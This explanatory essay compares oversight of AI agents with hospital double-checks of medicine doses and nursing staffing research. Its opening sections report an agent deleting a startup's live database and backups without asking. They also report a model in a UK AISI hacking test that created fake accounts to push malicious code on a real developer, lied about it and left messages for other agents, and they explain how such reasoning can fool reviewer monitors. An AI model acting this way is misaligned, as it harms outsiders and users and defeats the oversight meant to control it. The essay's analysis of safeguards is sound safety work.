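Before the recovery, Crane said that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion destroyed both. The newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. Jacobs describes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* how Crane spent hours with customers piecing together bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, but accepted that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a key to its live system on a company computer.

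Railway gives a different account of the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate copies off site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's call had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told Crane the data was recovered. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back, while PC Gamer reports only that Railway recovered a more recent backup.

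The two accounts can be reconciled, because a customer who sees no backups in the dashboard can't restore anything, even if a copy exists in another building. The off-site copy kept PocketOS from permanently losing months of data, but Crane and the car rental companies still spent a weekend doing emergency work.

It is unclear whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before it ran commands. Railway's account doesn't mention an approval prompt. Crane said the project had explicit safety rules, but a model can ignore those. One reader of Tom's Hardware suggested that programmers now commonly set their agents to approve everything automatically, but gave no evidence that PocketOS had done so. The agent wrote that it should have asked first, which suggests it didn't, but a model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

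### Railway's repairs

Railway changed some things within days and promised to look at others. It also pointed customers to its existing connection built for agents.

| Change | Status when Railway described it | Effect on a deletion like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions sent by programs can be undone for 48 hours | Made | Limits the loss |
| Railway delays deleting the backups as well | Made | Limits the loss |
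| A clearer choice between kinds of token | Under review | Prevents the loss if the customer picks a token limited to staging |
| A connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and reaches only chosen projects | Already available | Prevents the loss if the live project is left out and the agent finds no other token |

Abdelwahab writes that, with the 48-hour delay in place, "this issue can't happen moving forward". The delay does prevent the instant, permanent deletion of a volume, but an agent with the same token could still order the deletion, and someone would have to notice within two days to stop it. PocketOS would have noticed because its customers depended on the data every hour, but a company might not notice the loss of records it opens once a year. The delay also doesn't stop an agent from emptying the database stored on a volume while leaving the volume in place.

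A narrower token deals with these cases better, since an agent that can't reach the live system can't damage it by any method. But this protection depends on what customers do. A clearer screen for creating tokens doesn't narrow the tokens they have already saved on their computers, and an agent searching through files may find one. Railway was therefore right to fix the delay first, because it protects every customer, including those who have never thought about tokens.

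Railway's post also recommends a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members of their team. At the time, it covered two actions that open a service to the public internet, but not deletion.

### Who would have stopped the deletion?

An approval request showing the agent's command would have identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to mark it as live data. Even so, a careful approver would have had enough reason to refuse, or at least to ask why the agent wanted to delete storage when its task was to fix a problem in staging. This was a local violation, the kind that approval handles best. The main danger is that the approver might have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume held test data, which developers delete all the time.

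A tired approver would probably have let it through, as most of Anthropic's testers did with commands that were at least as plainly dangerous.

A reviewer model would have had a good chance of blocking the call, since the task didn't require deleting anything. But it might not have known which environment the volume belonged to, particularly if, like Anthropic's reviewer, it couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls. Reviewers also approve a good deal of overreach, so it could have let the call through.

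A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion even if no one was paying attention. The 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse it that afternoon.

### A hacking test on the real internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026, it was testing whether models acting as agents could break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, on machines that the institute had isolated from the rest of its systems.

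AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents used the internet to act against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

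In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the simulated network got software from GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and chose a real developer's project there. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The project never accepted the change, and the run ended when the agent reached its text limit.

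AISI found no evidence of real harm. The maintainer who prevented it was approving an individual action, in about the best conditions an approver can have, because they knew the project, had something to lose and were looking at a stranger's proposal. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

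### An alert meant for something else

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had begun unsanctioned activity on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alert because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, so an agent that hadn't needed Tor might have carried on for longer.

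AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable when models were weaker, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Rasmussen described how practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe. In this case the practice stayed the same, but the safety margin shrank as the models improved.

Some of the instructions also wrongly prohibited the network needed for the intended solution, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. No one had told the agents to avoid deceiving people on the internet, either. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need to be told.

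Experts disagreed about how bad the original design was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but had a reservation about its lack of purpose-built monitoring. Their views are closer than they sound because both were concerned about monitoring. Martin's criticism would apply equally to a test that was supposed to be sealed.

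### Replaying the attack

During a long task, software periodically replaces the full record of an agent's work with a summary, from which the agent continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used these summaries to replay the attack. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns while a program simulated the outside world, so nothing it did reached anyone.

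Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four statements to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence but did not act on it while pursuing its goal.

A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). This suggests that prohibiting attacks in the original instructions could have prevented much of the trouble, but that failure rate is still high for an order not to attack a stranger.

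The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument for this claim, all of which supported continuing. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it treated the year on the clock, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process to test this.

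To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six models exceeded 8%. When Mythos 5 did not try, it was usually because of a practical barrier in its environment, such as a blocked email connection or a failed attempt to open an account.

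### Who would have stopped the attack?

Approving actions is unusually hard in a hacking test because the task is to break into things, so an approver can't refuse a request just because it involves malicious code. These actions were wrong because their target was outside the test. A careful approver with a list of the test's machines would have questioned the new GitHub account and refused to let the agent submit the code. Without that list, even a careful approver might have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as the agent did. A tired approver would have seen the attack as one more in a long series of permitted ones.

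A reviewer model would have needed the same list, and it would also have had to not be misled by the agent's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring model would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning made them look legitimate. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from the reviewer in auto mode. But even with those messages hidden, the reviewer would still have needed to know whether the maintainer was part of the test.

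One part of the incident would have been hard to catch in any single run. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had set up separate runs, but the open internet connected them. An approver for one of the later runs might have seen only an agent logging in to an existing account.

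AISI could have prevented all of this at the network level by giving the agents a prepared store of tools and blocking every outside connection. Allowing GitHub alone would not have been enough, because GitHub accepts submissions as well as supplying tools. But a test without internet access is less realistic and may underestimate what a criminal with a good connection could do, which is what AISI exists to measure.

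AISI responded by controlling access more finely. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas it used to be the default. AISI has also introduced live monitoring of tests and is checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route. By October it had made the changes it promised and was resuming most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The network controls could have prevented the attack. Live monitoring would have shortened it from days to minutes, and might have prevented it if the monitor had been able to block actions as well as report them.

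### Being wrong about the conditions

AISI knew that its agents had internet access but misjudged what they would do with it. Anthropic did not know that some of its own tests had internet access. An outside partner had built hacking challenges in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and announced three incidents on 30 July. That search had missed a group of runs, and in August the company found among them a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

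The main weakness of environment oversight is that the people who set the conditions can be wrong about them, and nothing prompts them to find out. Railway's philosophy was that customers could undo every action, but one route didn't allow this, and Railway didn't fix it until an agent had used it. PocketOS had a key to its live system on a computer where an agent could find it. A wrong setting also affects every run or customer that relies on it, whereas a bad approval lets through only one action. That is why AISI had to search around 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

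Organisations can test for some of these errors, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands to find out whether approvers were paying attention. Railway could have deleted a dummy volume by every available route and tried to recover it. Anthropic's partner could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test before each run. Both checks take little effort, but neither would have helped AISI, because its connection was working as planned. AISI needed to reconsider its plan whenever it received a more capable model, which requires someone with the time and authority to do so.

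### The agents' own conduct

Tokens and network settings don't fully explain what happened, because the agents also behaved badly. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Some of those five may have been less capable, but the difference is too large to attribute to the internet connection, which all the models shared. At PocketOS, the agent guessed when it could have checked, despite written rules.

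Better conduct can also help where nobody foresaw the danger, and developers have made progress on it. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time on a test of destructive actions in live systems. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, failed 8.2% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time.

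But these scores are hard to rely on. Anthropic's newest models almost never attacked outsiders in the 100 simulated challenges, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would last in ordinary work. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better training. Good behaviour in one kind of situation also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Mythos Preview had scored 0.8% on destructive actions before Mythos 5 came out, yet within weeks of its release Mythos 5 was making fake accounts to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

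## Double-checking each dose of medicine in hospitals

Hospitals required approval of individual actions long before AI agents existed. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse has to check the dose and agree that it is right. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering idea of redundancy, duplicating a critical part in case one fails.

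*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. Most also required one for medicines given to children (78%) and for medicines given into a vein (77%). Most policies described the check in terms of the "five rights", which are the right patient, medicine, dose, time and route.

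### Two ways to check a dose

Suppose a doctor prescribes 3 mg of morphine by mouth. The ward usually stocks a solution with 10 mg per millilitre, so nurses are used to drawing up 0.3 mL. Today the cupboard holds only a weaker solution, with 1 mg per millilitre. The nurse draws up 0.3 mL out of habit, which contains a tenth of the prescribed dose.

In a primed check, the nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Morphine, 0.3 mL." The checker sees 0.3 mL in the syringe and agrees. In an independent check, the nurse says nothing about the dose. The checker reads the prescription and the bottle, works out that the patient needs 3 mL, and only then looks at the syringe.

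In a survey by Halligan and colleagues, a medication safety officer illustrated an independent check by contrasting the question "can you check this morphine?" with "what is this?" Of the 82 policies, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do such a check or why independence matters.

### Five thousand doses in Sydney

Westbrook led the largest direct observational study of these checks, at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

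The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did some kind of double-check for 93.5% of them, so an ordinary audit would have shown excellent compliance. But only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one.

| Policy on the dose | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | Completed a double-check | 3,332 | 72 |
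| Check required | Left the check out or incomplete | 231 | 71 |
| Check optional | Completed a double-check | 416 | 29 |
| Check optional | One nurse checked alone | 1,161 | 37 |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy as errors, and most of the errors had little potential for harm. Required checks made no clear difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a required check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The interval is wide because only 231 doses went without a full check, so a modest benefit is still possible.

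There were too few independent checks to analyse separately, so the researchers grouped them with the primed ones. The result is in effect about primed checks, and it leaves open whether independent checks would have worked.

When checks were optional and nurses chose to ask for one, the odds of an error were 29% lower, although only seven of these 416 checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that many had a specific doubt about the dose. A checker with a real question may pay more attention than one completing a routine. However, these were lower-risk medicines, and nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

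A study of 37,968 high-risk doses in an American children's intensive care unit also found no benefit from independent double-checks. According to Patient Safety Solutions, double-checked doses had no fewer medication incidents than single-checked doses, and patients' length of stay and death rate were no different. If nurses there checked doses the way nurses in Sydney did, few of the double-checks were independent in practice.

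### Why the check becomes a ritual

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the procedure. Reasons for skipping it included interruptions, crowded medicine rooms, heavy workloads, having no colleague free and believing that the particular dose carried little risk. Junior nurses were sometimes reluctant to ask a senior colleague in case they seemed to question that colleague's expertise.

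In one British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time for 11 of its 15 steps, but they independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. That step would have caught the mistake with the morphine, and it takes more thought than reading a name on a wristband.

Attempts to improve adherence had very different results. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers for the checker to sign, and documented checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72%. A neonatal unit in Malaysia retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, after which second checks of dose calculations fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers there blamed the difficulty of finding a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. A large Chinese hospital reported 100% adherence from inspections and nursing records. The Sydney study is a reason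 to be wary of figures like these, because a signature shows that two people took part but not that the second worked anything out.

For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England and interviewed 19 staff and parents. All three wards required independent checks for most medicines, but nurses completed very few. They usually talked each other through the dose instead, which the researchers call "performative at best".

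Nurses said they lacked the staff and time for a full check, and that much of it seemed unnecessary. One asked why they should repeat it for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a fair argument about the prescription, but the nurse has to prepare a new syringe every time, and Wednesday's check cannot catch a mistake in today's syringe.

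The rules also looked arbitrary to the people who followed them. A nurse could give a child an asthma inhaler alone, but needed a second nurse if the inhaler had a plastic spacer attached. When a safety officer asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the double-checking requirement for medicines taken by mouth, it immediately refused. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that the policy served the organisation's need for control more than it addressed the nurses' concerns.

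### When a second check finds more errors

The best evidence in favour of double-checking comes from simulations, in which researchers plant errors and count how many the nurses find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found a planted error and the other two thirds missed it, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who found it with a single check.

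*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that made sure double-checks were independent. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single checks and double-checks, in random order. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to find an error.

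| Nurses | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The gain came entirely from the experienced nurses, and the apparent loss among the less experienced ones could easily be due to chance. The overall gain was also smaller than two independent checks would produce. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), so a pair should find about 89%, but the pairs found 78%.

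Part of the shortfall is probably due to errors that are hard for anyone to see. But the researchers also found evidence of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Redundant machines don't have this problem, because a pump performs the same whether or not it has a spare.

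Westbrook's article summarizes the trial as showing that nurses were 10% less likely to find errors when working in pairs. This figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, since two nurses together found more errors than one nurse alone. Westbrook's stronger argument for ending mandatory checks is the time they take. Each independent check in the trial added about five minutes per set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said they could not do such checks on a busy ward.

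The trial also had favourable conditions, with a colleague always available and more than one chance to find an error for every two doses. But a simulation alone does not make people check well. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of Swiss hospital staff to give morphine to a mannequin, in a department that required independent checks for opioids. The typical pair carried out one of the seven parts of the double-check. The researchers had replaced the prescribed solution with one of a different strength and one meant for injection, and only 55% of pairs noticed. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but did not recognise the mistake.

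These failures make more sense if checking involves two skills. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Deciding whether a calculation or prescription is correct takes critical thinking, which a comparison does not require. Consistent with this distinction, NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) reports that double-checks were better than single checks at catching a drug taken from the wrong vial, but that their advantage was not statistically significant for doses calculated from a patient's weight.

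Double-checking has also gone well on real wards when it covered one well-defined task. Zhao and colleagues describe an American children's hospital that required two people to verify the settings of infusion pumps during scans under anaesthetic. The hospital made the check part of a pause the team already took before each procedure. The checkers were already in the room and had a specific setting to verify. Adherence rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they could affect a patient, though there was no comparison group.

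*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024), an observational study in Rio de Janeiro, is unusual because it concerns missed doses. It found them on 11 of 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked (4%) and on 27 of 192 others (14%). The paper describes this as a 30% reduction, but its own ratio of 0.30 means a reduction of about 70%. Checking a syringe cannot catch a forgotten dose, because no syringe was prepared, but checking the whole prescription plausibly could. However, the researchers relied on written records for both the checks and the missed doses. A nurse who keeps careful records would be more likely both to stamp the prescription and to tick off every dose, which could explain much of the difference.

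The usual compromise is to require a second check only for high-risk medicines, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives a weak reason to be cautious about this. Units that double-checked only high-risk medicines were more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked all medicines. But units with no second check did not clearly differ from those that double-checked everything, so the survey doesn't show that more checking leads to fewer errors.

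### Scanning the patient and the drug

In hospitals that use barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer compares both with the electronic prescription and warns of a mismatch. In one Dutch study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, barcode scanning automated five of the seven steps in the check. The nurses said it saved time and made them more likely to follow the procedure.

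A confident colleague can't influence a scanner's result, and the scanner compares the thousandth label the same way as the first. It would probably catch the weaker morphine if the system records the strength of each bottle. But if a nurse scans the right bottle and then draws up the wrong amount, the scan will still match.

Sutherland and colleagues observed hospital conditions that made the scanner harder to use. One of the hospitals used several systems for identifying patients, so nurses had to print a new wristband when a child arrived on the ward, and the printers often failed. The scanning equipment relied on laptops that nurses wheeled from room to room, and other staff often took them for other work. Liquid medicines smeared their labels, and the system could not read medicines that parents had brought from home.

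When a barcode was hard to scan, nurses overrode the scanner and signed for the dose by hand. One explained that struggling with the barcode would delay the patient's care. The nurse was choosing between a definite delay and an error that probably wasn't there, though the override would look careless in an audit. Managers kept encouraging staff to scan more, and some ward managers liked the data scanning produced. Replacing the printers and labels would have addressed the reasons nurses gave. The study explains why nurses bypass scanners, but the researchers did not count medication errors, so it can't show how many errors scanning prevents.

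Electronic systems can also weaken the human check. In Sydney, the odds that nurses would complete a required double-check were 28% lower with electronic charts than with paper ones. Both nurses had to log in to sign electronically, which took longer than signing a paper chart.

Another change is to remove the difficult step from the ward by having the hospital pharmacy prepare injections in advance. Dutch nurses said this made checking quicker because the ward had less to calculate and mix, but they complained that they could not see how the pharmacy had prepared the medicine. A mistake there could affect many patients, so the pharmacy needs good checks of its own.

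### From doses to an agent's commands

Most approval prompts for AI agents are primed checks. The agent proposes a command and may describe it as "Run the test suite", much as a nurse says "morphine, 0.3 mL". Anthropic removes one source of priming by hiding the agent's messages from its reviewer model. For a human approver, a separate program could similarly show what the command would change before the person sees the agent's explanation. At PocketOS, that could have meant asking an approver which customers' data was on the volume before showing them the request to delete it.

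Repetition is a problem in both settings, since Anthropic's 1,053 testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. The Sydney results suggest that people may pay more attention to a request prompted by real doubt than to a compulsory one, so it makes sense for agents to ask when the user's intention is unclear. This doesn't help when an agent is confident but wrong, as the nurse with the morphine was.

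Time matters less for agents if the checker is a program. A hospital has to take a nurse away from other patients, and Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate from the Sydney study that double-checking used 133 nurse-hours a day. A reviewer model is available immediately and doesn't have to correct a senior colleague. But two models can miss the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer, and then their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulated pairs of nurses found considerably fewer errors than two independent checks would have, and the same could be true of pairs of models.

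A nurse also has a written prescription for this patient and this dose, while an agent's approver often has no equivalent. Yang and colleagues provided one by adding a sentence to each request that stated which objects the agent could change. But unlike an injection, most of an agent's actions can be reversed, so a company can check many of them afterwards, when someone has time to look properly.

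## How hospital wards notice patients who are getting worse

A second nurse can check a dose only when someone is about to give one. Even if every dose is correct, a patient who is bleeding slowly after an operation can get worse for hours because nobody looks at them, or because somebody looks but doesn't call for help. Hospitals guard against such omissions with nursing surveillance, which depends heavily on how a ward is staffed and organised. Research on this surveillance therefore helps show whether better working conditions prevent deaths.

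### From a small fall in blood pressure to a call for help

In *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment*, Connell, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe surveillance as a cycle. A nurse assesses the patient, recognises a pattern, works out what it might mean and raises the alarm if necessary. Then the nurse starts again, because the patient's condition keeps changing.

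For *Concept Analysis of Nursing Surveillance Using a Hybrid Model*, Kim and Cho (2023) interviewed ten experienced Korean nurses about how they notice patients who are getting worse. One described a patient whose blood pressure was usually 120 to 130 but had slipped to 100, with little change in heart rate. The nurse asked if the patient felt dizzy. The patient felt slightly dizzy and also felt sick, so the nurse suspected bleeding.

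Each of these signs has many harmless explanations. The nurse knew the patient's usual blood pressure and thought to ask about dizziness, and so could connect the signs. Kim and Cho distinguish this from monitoring, which collects data without evaluating it or deciding what to do. The nurses also described checking what the previous shift had told them against the patient's condition. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early for much the same reason.

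Slow decline is hard to see one reading at a time. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 128, then 121, 114, 107 and 100 at successive checks. Each reading is only 7 below the last, but the total fall is 28. During that time, a colleague may have double-checked a painkiller and an antibiotic and correctly approved both without asking about blood pressure, because neither check involved it.

A hospital's surveillance capacity consists of the organisational features that strengthen or weaken this work, including the number of registered nurses, their education, expertise and experience, and the environment they practise in, such as whether managers support them and doctors listen to them. All of these belong to the ward's environment in the sense used for AI agents, and a hospital administrator can improve them without assessing individual patients.

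### Counting failures to rescue

Failure to rescue means the death of a patient after a complication that might have been treated in time. Researchers usually can't tell which deaths were avoidable, so they calculate a simpler rate:

failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with complications ÷ all patients with complications

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people, and all the deaths follow complications.

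| Invented example | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a complication | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 20 | 50 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 10% | 25% |

Complications are equally common in both hospitals, so the surgeons may be equally careful. If the patients are similar, Hospital B's problem probably lies in what happens after a complication begins.

Real hospitals show a similar pattern. Researchers ranked American hospitals by their death rates after general and vascular surgery, adjusted for patients' risk, and divided them into five groups. The data covered 84,730 patients from 2005 to 2007.

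| | Hospitals with the lowest death rates | Hospitals with the highest death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 39 deaths after major complications per 1,000 patients in the worst group. Matching the best group's complication rate alone would have lowered that to about 35, while matching its rescue rate alone would have lowered it to about 23.

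The researchers sorted hospitals by deaths, so the groups were bound to differ in deaths. The small difference in complications is the informative result.

The rate also depends on which complications staff record. *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* covers 6,413 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery. Of the 3,533 with a recorded complication, 857 died, a rate of 24.3%. Another 172 patients died with no recorded complication, so the rate leaves them out. If the invented Hospital B began recording 100 minor, nonfatal complications, its rate would fall from 25% to 17% even though no more patients survived.

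In *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) found that the odds of death differed by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst Swiss hospitals, even after adjustment for measured differences between patients. They call for research into what these hospitals do differently. Nurses may be more vigilant in some hospitals than in others, but rescue also depends on whether a surgeon comes and whether intensive care has a free bed.

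### Staffing and deaths

Most research on surveillance capacity compares hospitals at a single point in time. Bourgon Labelle, Audet and colleagues (2019), in *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?*, reviewed 44 studies of surgical patients, 39 of which had this design. Deaths within 30 days and failures to rescue were less common in hospitals with more nurses, more nurses with degrees and more supportive working environments.

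The pattern was weaker for deaths in hospital. Of 16 studies of staffing levels, three found a clear link, eight found none and five had mixed results. The ten studies of heart complications after surgery mostly found no consistent link with staffing. This roughly fits the idea that more nurses help hospitals to rescue patients but do little to prevent complications, although ten studies aren't enough to establish it.

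These comparisons can mislead because a hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment and healthier patients. Researchers adjust for such differences, but only the ones they can measure. Bourgon Labelle and colleagues found only one study of overtime, and it linked more overtime to fewer deaths in hospital, which few people would take as evidence that overtime itself prevents deaths.

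Comparing a ward with itself over time removes the effect of constant differences between hospitals. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* followed 138,133 patients on general wards from 2012 to 2015 and compared each day's staffing with that ward's average. The risk of death rose by 3% for every day a patient spent on the ward with fewer registered nurses than usual. Since 4.1% of all patients died, this is roughly one additional death for every 800 patients who experience such a day. The risk also rose by 5% for days when each nurse had over 25% more admissions than usual.

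Other things could still vary from day to day, such as an outbreak that makes patients sicker and keeps nurses at home. The same problem makes the results for nursing assistants, who have less training, hard to interpret. Deaths were more common when a ward had unusually few assistants, but also when it had unusually many. Assistants may be a poor substitute for registered nurses, or wards may call in more assistants when patients are already in danger.

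A much larger figure comes from eight public hospitals in Catalonia. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* reports that patients whose wards had over 90% of the nursing hours they needed were 59% less likely to die in hospital than other patients. Average coverage was only 65.5%, which made the study unusually well suited to looking for harm from understaffing. But sicker patients need more nursing hours, so a ward with sicker patients has lower coverage than a ward with the same number of nurses and healthier patients. Low coverage is therefore partly a sign of severe illness, and unless the study fully adjusted for severity, 59% overestimates the effect of staffing.

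### Queensland's staffing law

In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that had similar patients but no required ratios. The study used the records of about 232,000 patients from before the law took effect and about 257,000 from two years later.

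| Change after two years | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower (95% interval 5% to 16% lower) | 7% higher (3% lower to 17% higher) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change (5% lower to 4% higher) | 6% higher (1% to 12% higher) |

Patients' stays also became shorter in both groups, but by about 5% more in the hospitals with ratios. Where each nurse had one fewer patient, the odds of death fell by 7% (confidence interval 1% to 14%). McHugh and colleagues calculated that the shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses.

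This is the best evidence here that staffing itself makes a difference, because it compares hospitals with their own past and the push to hire came from a law rather than from each hospital's managers. But the government did not choose the hospitals at random. If it also gave them better equipment or more attention, any benefit from those would be counted as an effect of the law. Staffing data were reliable for only 36 of the 55 hospitals, and the 7% estimate is only just distinguishable from chance.

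The result also suggests that double-checking takes time nurses could use to watch patients, a drawback that a study of medication errors would miss. At the children's hospital in Sydney, double-checks took the equivalent of more than 16 eight-hour shifts a day. If extra nursing time saves lives because nurses notice more, some of those hours might do more good at the bedside. Neither the Queensland study nor the Sydney one tested moving hours in this way, and patients would not benefit if a hospital simply cut the hours.

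### Is it because nurses notice more?

Having more nurses could save lives in other ways, such as by getting treatment to patients on time or keeping them clean. Connell and colleagues tried to isolate the role of surveillance. They used a 2018 survey of 1,597 Queensland nurses, who rated their working environment and their hospital's safety culture, which includes whether staff feel free to question their superiors. The nurses also reported how often they carried out 16 kinds of physical assessment.

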